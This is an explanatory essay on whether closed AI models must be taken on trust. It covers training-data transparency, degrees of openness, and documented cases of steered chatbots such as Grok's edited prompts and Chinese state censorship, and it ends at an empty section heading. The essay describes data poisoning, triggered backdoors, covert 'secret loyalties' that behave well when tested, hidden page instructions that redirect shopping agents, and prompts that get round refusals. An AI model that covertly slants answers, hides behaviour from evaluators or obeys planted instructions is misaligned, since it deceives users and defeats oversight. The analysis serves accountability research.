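# Training data transparency, trust in closed AI models and the risk of hidden manipulation

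## What users of an AI model can and cannot see

A large language model is a computer system that has learned to continue text by training on a vast amount of it. People use such models to answer questions, write code, summarise documents and choose between products. Most of them use a website or an app, where the model's replies are nearly all they see. The company keeps secret the training data, the training procedure and often the instructions that accompany each conversation. A user who suspects that a model favours some product, party or government can therefore do little except ask it more questions. Judging a model by its answers alone is called black-box testing.

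A closed model is one that a company offers only as a service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, but usually not the data it was trained on. The developer of a fully transparent model also publishes all or most of the training data and the training pipeline, meaning the code, settings and procedures that turn the data into weights.

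### The layers behind an answer

Training data is all the text and other material a model learns from, at every stage of its training. The first stage, pretraining, uses a large part of the public web. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb, a collection of web pages used for pretraining, holds up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Later stages use smaller, more deliberately chosen datasets. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further, often on example conversations, to change its behaviour. People or other AI models also rate its answers, and developers use this feedback to train it towards the kind that scored well. Much of a chatbot's manner, including what it refuses and how it treats a contested question, comes from these later stages.

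Anyone can search the training data of a fully transparent model, although some developers publish only a list of web addresses, and the pages behind them can change or vanish (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, *Can Open Be Too Open?*, 2026). For closed models and most open-weight ones, the public gets at best a description with few details. In the summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content that it published under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI names its web crawler but none of the private datasets it obtained from third parties, which it describes as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". In its own summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, the technical report that accompanied the model, Anthropic called the training data a "proprietary mix" of public web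 material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in that part of its system card (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

The pipeline determines what happens to the raw material, including which pages a filter removes, how often a source appears and which answers earn a reward. A developer can publish the pipeline's code, settings, logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved part-way through training). Zingg and colleagues note, however, that nobody has settled how much of this an "open pipeline" must contain. Developers of closed models and most developers of open-weight models keep the pipeline private. In *Behold Mythos!*, the newsletter The Batch listed the number of weights, architecture, training data and methods of Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

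A model can have a trillion weights, as Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI does. Users of a closed model have no access to the weights; they send text to the company's computers and receive text back. Users of an open-weight or fully transparent model can run the weights on their own machines, study them, alter them, and be sure that the model they use is the one they tested. But they cannot tell from the weights alone where a given opinion came from, because training turns documents into numerical values that do not point back to the documents, as Hohensinner and colleagues explain.

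All of this is in place before the user arrives. The remaining layers come into play with each conversation.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider gives the model before the user's message. The provider can edit it to change the model's answers quickly, without new training. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two successive versions of Claude Fable. The newer one prohibited drawing known cartoon characters and included a sample exchange in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. When Willison entered the same request, the model's reply matched the sample almost word for word, including the offer of a skateboarding axolotl as a substitute.

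Willison could do this because Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts of its consumer apps. It does not publish the prompt for its coding tool, Claude Code, and even the published text is incomplete. When Willison asked the model about a tool for ending abusive conversations, it described rules missing from the published prompt and attributed them to further blocks of instructions that cover memory, web search and other features. The evidence for those blocks is the model's own account. Someone who runs an open-weight or fully transparent model at home writes the system prompt, but someone who uses the same model through another company's website is in the same position as a closed-model user with respect to that prompt.

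Many assistants also search the web or a company's files and give the model what they find along with the question. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish this input from training data because it affects the current answer without changing the model's weights. Users often see links to the sources, but unless they run the search software themselves, they seldom see the full text the model received or why the search ranked those pages first. This is true no matter how open the model is. An outsider can exploit the search step without altering the model. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a vendor who hides instructions on a product page so that shopping agents buy a more expensive item.

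The model a user chooses may not be the one that answers. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer questions on some topics, and that this would happen in under 5% of sessions on average. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards for different customers, and this is also true of the 5.2 versions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users whom the company flags as potentially high risk, so two people who ask the same question may get different treatment.

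Anthropic disclosed another case in the *System Card* for Fable 5. At launch, the model had safeguards that made it less effective at helping to build rival frontier models, and the company wrote that users would not be able to see them. The public therefore knew that the safeguards existed, but individual users could not tell when they were active. Someone who downloads a model's weights can at least check which model they have by comparing the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) with the one the developer published.

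### Degrees of openness

A model's weights, data and pipeline can each be open or closed. Zingg and colleagues sorted well-known models by which of these their developers made open. The table shows a selection, as of October 2026.

| What the developer publishes | Examples |
|---|---|
| None of the three | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3, xAI's Grok 4 |
| Data or pipeline or both, but no weights | No notable example |
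| Weights only | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Weights and data | Zyphra's Zamba2, SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) |
| Weights, pipeline and all or most of the data | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) |

The last row can include models with some data missing from their release. Nvidia, for instance, held back part of Nemotron 3's data because it had no right to redistribute it.

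The second row is empty, although a company could technically publish its training data and still sell access to the model. Outsiders could then search the data for planted material while the company kept control of the weights. But publishing data exposes a company to copyright and privacy claims, and Zingg and colleagues report that this legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less of it. For now, anyone who wants to read the training data of a notable model has to choose one whose weights are also public, which carries a separate risk because anyone can retune them.

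The term "open source AI" does not fit this table well. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, released a definition for AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete training code and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself can stay private where the developer cannot legally share it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that medical records are confidential and that laws that let a developer train on a text often limit sharing it. Volunteers who tested the definition found that OLMo and Pythia met it and that Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

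Both sides of the dispute agree that releasing the weights alone is not enough. Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that a user who has the weights, but lacks the code and has neither the data nor a description of it, cannot fully inspect why a model gives a certain output. The two sides disagree about whether a developer may describe the training data without releasing it. FOSS Force (2025) reported that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, still rejected the Initiative's definition of open source AI a year after its release, and listed the lack of a requirement for open training data among the main complaints against it. Zingg and colleagues also consider the looser standard insufficient. The Initiative answers that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, which may well be true. But the critics' argument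 is stronger when the aim is to find hidden manipulation, because the description of the withheld data comes from the developer whose honesty is in doubt. The argument continues, and in November 2026 the Initiative announced *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of meetings on the definition's future.

### Who could manipulate a model

Hidden manipulation is influence on users that someone deliberately built into a model and did not disclose. The developer has the most power to do this because it controls the data, the pipeline and the weights, and for a closed model also the system prompt and the served version. Zingg and colleagues imagine a developer whose AI agent covertly sends users' data back to the company. Such a developer has no internal controls to get past and only has to make sure the product survives outside scrutiny.

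An insider acts against the rest of the organisation and must get past code review, data audits and pre-release tests. Insiders typically target the fine-tuning and feedback data, most of which comes from private sources that outsiders cannot access. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) adds that an insider can study the company's data filters and write material to evade them. It singles out executives, who can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need. When the insider is the chief executive, it is harder to separate the insider's actions from the developer's.

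Outsiders can plant material on public websites and wait for a developer to collect it. This is a form of data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change what the model learns to do. These outsiders control only a tiny share of the data and do not know whether or when anyone will train on it. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray", but they also cite a 2025 case in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The planted text let users get around the model's safety rules, but it was not an attempt to sway those users.

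The fourth party acts after release, downloading a model's weights, altering them, and offering the result under the original name on a website that looks genuine. A hash comparison would expose the swap, but Zingg and colleagues note that not every user knows to make one. This attack requires published weights, so it threatens users of open-weight and fully transparent models, while users of closed models are exposed mainly to the other three parties.

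### Slant, backdoor and secret loyalty

What these parties might build in differs in how easily anyone can find it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three grades.

The mildest form of manipulation is systematic ideological bias, such as when attackers poison a model to favour the Chinese Communist Party. This bias is one kind of slant, which is a consistent tilt in a model's answers towards a view, product, person or state, whether intended or not. A shopping assistant is slanted, for example, if it ranks one maker's vacuum cleaners slightly above equally good rivals for every user. Because the tilt is always present, an evaluator can detect a broad political bias by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. Banerjee and Aarne say that removing the tilt is harder, because developers struggle to trace it to particular training examples and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

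A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a travel assistant might give fair advice except when a message contains a certain discount code, which makes it push one airline, so testers who never type the code would see nothing wrong.

A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to advance a particular person's or group's interests covertly. In the most serious form, the model needs no trigger and works out for itself how to serve that person or group. An AI office assistant loyal to one supplier might summarise a competitor's bid unfavourably, later leave a complaint about that supplier out of a briefing, and behave perfectly whenever it seemed that someone was testing it. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence for this form of loyalty, but might soon acquire both.

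The boundary between the last two grades is blurred. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician by encouraging users towards extreme acts, but only when a user already showed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. They call this a narrow secret loyalty and place it on a spectrum that begins with the fixed-trigger backdoor. A loyalty can therefore have an activation condition. Its distinguishing feature is that it serves somebody in particular, across situations that the trainer did not have to specify individually.

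Many slants in AI models are unintended. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments with upfront costs and later payoffs to a fictional company. The recommendations leaned towards the personal interests of the chief executive the model reported to, though it had not been instructed to favour them. From the outside, this looks like a secret loyalty, but nobody had trained the models to serve that executive. Other unintended slants come from unbalanced source material or the training procedure. A model can also pick up traits from another model that generated part of its training data, without its developer noticing.

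Hidden manipulation requires both intent and concealment, and a user who sees only a model's answers can establish neither. Anthropic deliberately told Claude to refuse song lyrics, for example, but this was not hidden manipulation because it published the instruction. Even investigators who can inspect the training data may be unable to tell who was responsible. If they found a backdoor in a developer's published training data, it could have come from a web page that somebody else had poisoned.

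## The argument that a closed model must be taken on trust

Advocates of transparency argue that users of a closed model have only the provider's word to rely on.

1. People rely on AI models for advice and decisions.
2. The companies that provide the models have commercial or political motives to steer that advice.
3. Users of a closed model cannot inspect what caused an answer.
4. A subtle slant looks like an ordinary answer.
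5. Therefore, users who trust a closed model are relying on the provider's word.
6. Anyone who has a model's weights, training data and pipeline can look for manipulation without the provider's help.
7. Therefore, publishing all three would make users less dependent on the provider's word.

Statements 5 and 7 are inferences. The others are empirical claims, although one of them, that users cannot inspect a closed model, is true almost by definition. Most of the dispute is about how hard a slant is to notice and how much outsiders could find in the published material.

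### Reliance, motive and concealment

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October 2026, reports that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week to "explore ideas, compare options ...". OpenAI was addressing advertisers, who want to influence those decisions. More than 100,000 of them had run campaigns in the eight months since the ads began. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the figure at 20,000 in late August and describes the ads as a way to help cover the company's AI costs. Owners and governments can also have political motives, and some have acted on them.

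Having a motive does not mean that a provider acts on it. Before the ads started, OpenAI promised "answer independence" in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), meaning that ads would be separate and labelled, and would not influence the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design that fits this promise, in which one system writes the reply and another, which includes its own language model, interprets the conversation and looks for a matching ad. ChatGPT may work exactly this way, but users cannot observe either system, so they have to rely on OpenAI's account.

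Anthropic keeps Claude free of ads, and its *Claude is a space to think* explains why users would struggle to notice if a company broke such a promise. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no advertisers would go through possible causes, such as stress or habits. An assistant influenced by advertising would also have a chance to sell something, and the user might be unable to tell whether a suggestion had a commercial motive. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in making this point, but the point applies to any provider, including Anthropic.

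Repeated questioning can expose a slant, but a shopper who asks once sees a single plausible recommendation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight, as a company deploying them might. Most of the models recommended it, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative. This follow-up paper also tested prompts that an ordinary user could use to counter the nudge. The best one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two from OpenAI.

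So a slant can be easy to miss but also easy to counteract, at least when it comes from an instruction. One trained into the weights might be harder to counteract. The experiment also exposes a gap in the argument, because publishing the training data would not have revealed a slant that came from the operator and not from training.

### Mostaque's and Ai2's versions

Emad Mostaque founded Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and now runs a venture called the Intelligent Internet. His argument is mostly about motive. In a December 2024 podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, he called advertising "effectively manipulation" and expected models from advertising companies to become more manipulative over time. He borrows the term "revenue evil curve" from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency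 platform Ethereum. On this view, once money comes in, the owner of a service that everybody depends on begins to restrict access or optimise for income, and ends up acting against the users.

In *The Last Economy* (2025), an interview transcript published by The Singju Post, Mostaque compared models to employees or graduates whom people bring in without knowing where they went to school or whom they represent. He had made a similar comparison on the podcast, saying that parents want to know a teacher's CV and, in the UK, the result of a criminal-records check, and that they should want the same for an AI that spends hours with their child. But the teacher comparison supports a weaker requirement than publishing the training data, because a government agency checks a teacher's record without making the result public. By that standard, it would be enough for a body that parents trust to inspect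 the data in private.

Mostaque wants open weights and open data for models used in health, education and government, where he thinks nobody should accept a black box. He says a patient's model should serve the patient, not an insurer or a drug company. He also thinks the data for such models is limited and obtainable; for a Mexican medical model, for example, it is in Mexico's medical textbooks. He puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's most capable models in a separate class of "expert systems" and allows that these may stay proprietary.

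Mostaque's company has launched a transparent system for governments to draft and analyse policy, which citizens can run themselves to check the output. This would expose an official who misreported the model's answer or quietly used a different model, but not a slant in the model itself, because the citizens' copy would have the same slant.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit that develops OLMo, puts less weight on motive. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence "rather than relying solely on a developer's assurances". This applies even to an honest company, which can be mistaken about its own model. Ai2's *More than open*, a statement of its approach, calls open pretraining data a "must have" for understanding how a model behaves. Ali Farhadi, then Ai2's chief executive, was blunter in 2024.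 According to Axios' *Allen Institute CEO*, he said the industry had broken the public's trust by releasing AI "prematurely at scale" and could not win it back until researchers had full access to the data.

The studies that Ai2 lists as evidence were not searches for deliberate manipulation. One, by Arb Research and several universities, used OLMo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that reworded copies of test questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is. This shows that outsiders can use published data to test the kind of claim developers make, but a planted slant would be harder to find because somebody would have tried to hide it.

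Mostaque and Ai2 both build open models, so they benefit if people accept the argument. Zingg and colleagues, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, doubt the proposed remedy but agree about the problem. They argue that the user of a closed model must trust the developer about everything, from the training process to the effects of the next update.

### The comparison with open-source software

Farhadi also asked whether it would be better for a handful of people to be able to fix AI's problems or "millions of experts". This is a familiar argument for open-source software. Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read, and a compiler turns it into the program users run, which is very hard to read. If the developer publishes the source code, strangers can search it for bugs and hidden functions. According to the "many-eyes principle", enough independent reviewers will find every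 bug.

Reading the source code is useful only if the program was built from it. Reproducible builds let anyone check this by compiling the published code under controlled conditions and comparing the result, bit by bit, with the program the developer distributes. A dishonest developer must therefore either hide the malicious function in code that strangers will read or ship a program that strangers can show does not match its code.

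Some critics dispute the principle even for software. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. They also cite flaws in open code that went unnoticed for years. But most such flaws are accidental, so these findings are weak evidence about whether publishing code discourages deliberate ones.

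Zingg and colleagues mainly argue that the comparison fails for language models because outsiders cannot practically repeat a training run and get the same weights, developers have no cheap and reliable way to patch a flaw, a flawed model can harm people who never use it, and nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its weights or its enormous training data. Patching and harm to bystanders matter more for misuse than for hidden manipulation. The lack of repeatable training and the difficulty of reading a model weaken the comparison more here, because they remove the equivalents of the reproducible build and the readable source.

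The table condenses their comparison of what a user has to take on trust in each case.

| | What the user must trust | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The whole training process, the absence of planted behaviour, the version served and all later updates | Only the model's answers, for example by repeating benchmarks or testing for a swapped model |
| Fully transparent model | That the published data and pipeline produced the weights, that the data contains no concealed backdoor, and any closed models used in development | The answers, plus the data, code, weights and file hashes, and parts of the training by retraining |
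| Open-source software | That enough people reviewed the code properly, and that the build tools and other components are sound | The source code, and its match with the program |

Zingg and colleagues make a strong case that a fully transparent model does not deserve as much trust as well-reviewed open-source software. But the argument for transparency only requires that a transparent model be more trustworthy than a closed one, and the table supports that. Users have to trust the developer for fewer things, and a developer who wants to cheat faces all the obstacles a closed developer does, plus outsiders who can inspect the data and code. But Zingg and colleagues also conclude that open data and weights do not meaningfully help anyone detect a poisoned model. If they are right, publication helps least against a carefully hidden backdoor, where users most need help.

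The software comparison has also shaped definitions of openness. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) describe the Open Source Initiative's AI definition as largely an adaptation of its software definition. But the comparison fits some parts of a model better than others. The training pipeline is mostly ordinary code, so the many-eyes principle applies to it. Reviewers could find a data loader that feeds the model documents in a manipulative order, but could not detect that intention by reading the weights.

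### Reputation, liability and deterrence

A provider can be deterred from secretly steering its users, or caught doing it, even if it never publishes its training data. If caught, it could lose many of those users. OpenAI says it puts user trust above revenue, and Anthropic has made the absence of ads a selling point, so each has a reason to publicise the other's lapses. Many countries ban disguised advertising, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that users would not see. Employees can also leak information.

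Advocates reply that a company faces these penalties only if the breach is discovered. A company can also loosen a commitment without breaking it. In January 2026 OpenAI said that during its test it would not show ads near sensitive topics such as health. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that the company now accepted some health ads and had changed its rules four times since March. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, had pointed out that OpenAI made its pledges while reserving the right to "evolve" its advertising programme. These changes concern ads that users can see and do not show that ads affect the answers, but they support the warning in Anthropic's post that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. Anthropic can also change its own commitment, since it promises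 only to be open about its reasons if it ever reconsiders.

Advocates also argue that publication deters manipulation even if outsiders rarely catch it. Suppose that steering users would earn a company $200 million and that exposure would cost it $10 billion. With a 1% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $100 million and steering is profitable, but a 3% chance raises the expected loss to $300 million, more than the company would earn. Publishing the data could therefore be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of discovery only slightly.

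Zingg and colleagues consider this argument but doubt that the effect is large when detection is so weak. Software developers know that anyone can rebuild their code and expose a mismatch. A model developer faces no such test, and could even publish data that differs from what it used. The company might also suffer less from exposure than the example assumes, because it could blame an outsider for a backdoor in its data. That excuse would be less convincing for a line in the company's own code or for fine-tuning examples its staff wrote, so deterrence should be stronger there.

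The deterrent may grow stronger over time, because once others have copied a dataset, the developer cannot take it back and researchers can search it again with better tools. Zingg and colleagues say that open data would become significantly more valuable if someone developed a scanning method that found backdoors in training data. A developer planning a manipulation now would have to bet that nobody will invent such a method while exposure could still hurt the company. The deterrent effect is plausible but so far unmeasured, and publishing the data could do harm if it led users to trust a model that nobody had examined closely.

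Competition restrains a provider only if customers can recognise a worse product and switch to another provider, and they may never notice a hidden slant. Chatham House, the British policy institute, wrote of closed AI systems in an "increasingly concentrated market". It noted that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with openness in its brand identity, and that the French company Mistral, which started as an open-source lab, kept its Mistral Large model closed in early 2024. Mistral has since published the weights of a newer version.

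### Products that nobody inspects, and the limits of openness

People take medicines and board aircraft without inspecting them, but regulators inspect both on their behalf. A medicines agency, for example, reads trial data that most patients never look at. This comparison is a reason not to rely on an AI developer's word, though it does not show that the public must see everything about a model. Under the arrangement Zingg and colleagues describe for a closed model, the developer would give a government or outside auditor access to the model's components and allow unannounced checks that the model it serves is the one it promised.

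They add that a model receives less scrutiny when only a few people can examine it. A government auditor would also be poor protection if the government itself wanted the model slanted. Publishing the training data would at least let researchers in other countries examine it. For commercial manipulation, though, a competent and independent inspector could remove much of the user's dependence on the provider without making the data public.

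Openness also reduces corporate power less than its supporters sometimes hope. Others can build on a published model, and Ai2 argues that without such releases, a few companies would have more control over the field's direction. But Zingg and colleagues point out that smaller organisations may still be unable to afford the computing power to train their own. A country that depends on someone else's published model can keep running it indefinitely, but must wait for others to produce a better one.

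The argument about trust still holds despite this objection, because it requires only that outsiders be able to check what a powerful company has built. But some checks are expensive too. A university can search a published dataset for a company's name, while very few organisations have the resources to retrain a large model to see whether the data really produced it, and some of those are the developer's competitors.

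## Known cases of models steered without users being told

Chatbots have already favoured an owner's or a government's views without users being told. In some documented cases, investigators identified which layer of the system was responsible, and in a few the company confirmed it. Intent is much harder to establish, and only some of these cases come close to hidden manipulation.

### Edits to Grok's instructions

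On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. SpaceDaily quotes Grok telling one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Models can invent such explanations, but this one was plausible because Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people".

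xAI confirmed the next night that there had been an instruction. According to its statement, which Gizmodo quoted, someone had modified Grok's system prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, without authorisation, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The person had got around the company's review process for prompt changes, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. xAI did not disclose who it was, as Neowin pointed out. If the company's account is right, this was an insider acting against the organisation, but outsiders cannot rule out that somebody senior approved the change. Publishing Grok's training data would have revealed nothing, because the instruction was never in it. xAI responded with a more relevant kind of disclosure and began to post Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

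Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot and "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update went live late on 7 July and ran for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that the update had unexpectedly brought outdated instructions back into use. According to The Decoder, one effect was that Grok mirrored the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

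Some of the relevant wording was public. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted that xAI updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". But a published prompt can be incomplete, as Claude's is, and anyone who read Grok's on GitHub presumably did not know that other code was about to add more instructions. The episode was probably a blunder, since it is hard to see what xAI could have gained from it.

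The company also changed Grok's answers in less dramatic ways. Fortune (2025) reported complaints of a renewed rightward tilt after Grok received a new instruction to assume that some media information was biased. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes another case, in which a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer to the same question became "low fertility rates", a concern of Musk's.

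The New York Times then measured how Grok's answers had shifted. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, the interface that software developers use. They repeated the questions with the system prompts xAI had used at different times, in effect recreating older versions of the chatbot. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025). The edits therefore steered Grok only imperfectly. The method depends on having the old prompts, which xAI had been publishing since May.

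### Grok's searches for its owner's opinion

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a contested question. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (*Grok*, 2025) reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt by asking the model which side it supported and demanding a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict, and it answered "Israel". Another user reported a run in which Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

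Grok's system prompt did not mention Musk, and it included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so looked for Musk's position when asked for its own. Changing "who do you support" to "who should one support" produced a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides, which fits that guess. xAI soon gave much the same explanation and added an instruction to the prompt for Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

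If that explanation is correct, nobody chose to make Grok defer to Musk, and the tendency came from the model's training and affected the answer through the search step. Someone reading the training data would probably have found only ordinary pages that name Musk as xAI's owner. Any fine-tuning examples that rewarded the model for agreeing with the company would have been more revealing. Users found the behaviour because Grok displayed its searches.

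Search also seems to have mattered in a newer dispute. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo, led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections. Grok 4.7, whose developer is now called SpaceXAI, picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the API with a prompt that demanded a choice, and that the ChatGPT app declines such requests. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the apps' refusals and produced largely the same recommendations.

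Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when researchers cut off its web access. This suggests that much of its electoral bias depended on which pages it retrieved, many of them conservative, though Parikh thinks that a model's own implicit values influence what it searches for. The researchers also found that some requests to Grok carried extra instructions that users could not see.

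### State-aligned answers in Chinese models

China's published rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Services that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Developers change their models at the state's demand. Users elsewhere may never have heard of these rules, and a model's evasive answers do not mention them.

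Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models often refused to answer: Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3%. A refusal at least shows the user that something is missing, but other answers were false, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China.

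Censors have been removing material from the Chinese internet for decades, which might alone explain these differences. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. The models refused less often, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and other models. The differences between models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which a general lack of skill or data would not explain. ChatGLM, which refused least, was released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

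*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made a tighter comparison by keeping each request the same and changing only the country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse help with political activity in China than with identical activity in a foreign or fictional place. They also refused more often when a request would help people organise, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. General caution about politics would not explain these differences, but they match earlier research which found that Chinese censors target collective action more than criticism.

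Whether a model censors its answers can also depend on the language of the question. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes how the Chinese model GLM-Z1 accurately answered 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about the Tiananmen Square killings, but refused questions in Chinese about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The model therefore had the information. An evaluator who tested it only in English would have concluded that it was uncensored.

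In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The absolute rates were modest, at 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Using a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). CAISI is not a neutral party, since the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates", but its findings agree with the academic work. Its published evaluation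 of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost.

Political restrictions vary across the market. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested nineteen models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, and ten of them treated these much like any other political topic. Claude Opus 5 complied 83% of the time with the China-critical claims and 70% of the time with the harmless ones used for comparison. But censorship explained part of the low compliance rate of models from the two Chinese labs in the test.

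Published training data would have exposed this steering only if the developer had trained it into the model. If a developer used example conversations to teach a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen, anyone who could read the fine-tuning data would find them. A filter on the provider's own servers would not appear in the data. Liu and colleagues could not distinguish between the two methods, though the difference between China and other countries also appeared in open-weight models, where every copy includes any restriction in the weights.

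Researchers have used published data to find a less direct form of state influence. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for text that matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found more than 3.1 million matching documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked only official websites would have missed most of them. The researchers could not search the training data of commercial models, so they inferred its contents by giving the models the first ten words of distinctive state phrases. The models completed these phrases correctly 3% to almost 10% of the time.

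Those commercial models included Western ones, whose developers had no evident wish to praise the Chinese government. Slant also occurs in models from outside China. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures. It found differences between regions, and significant differences over progressive values among American models.

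### Less secure code from DeepSeek-R1

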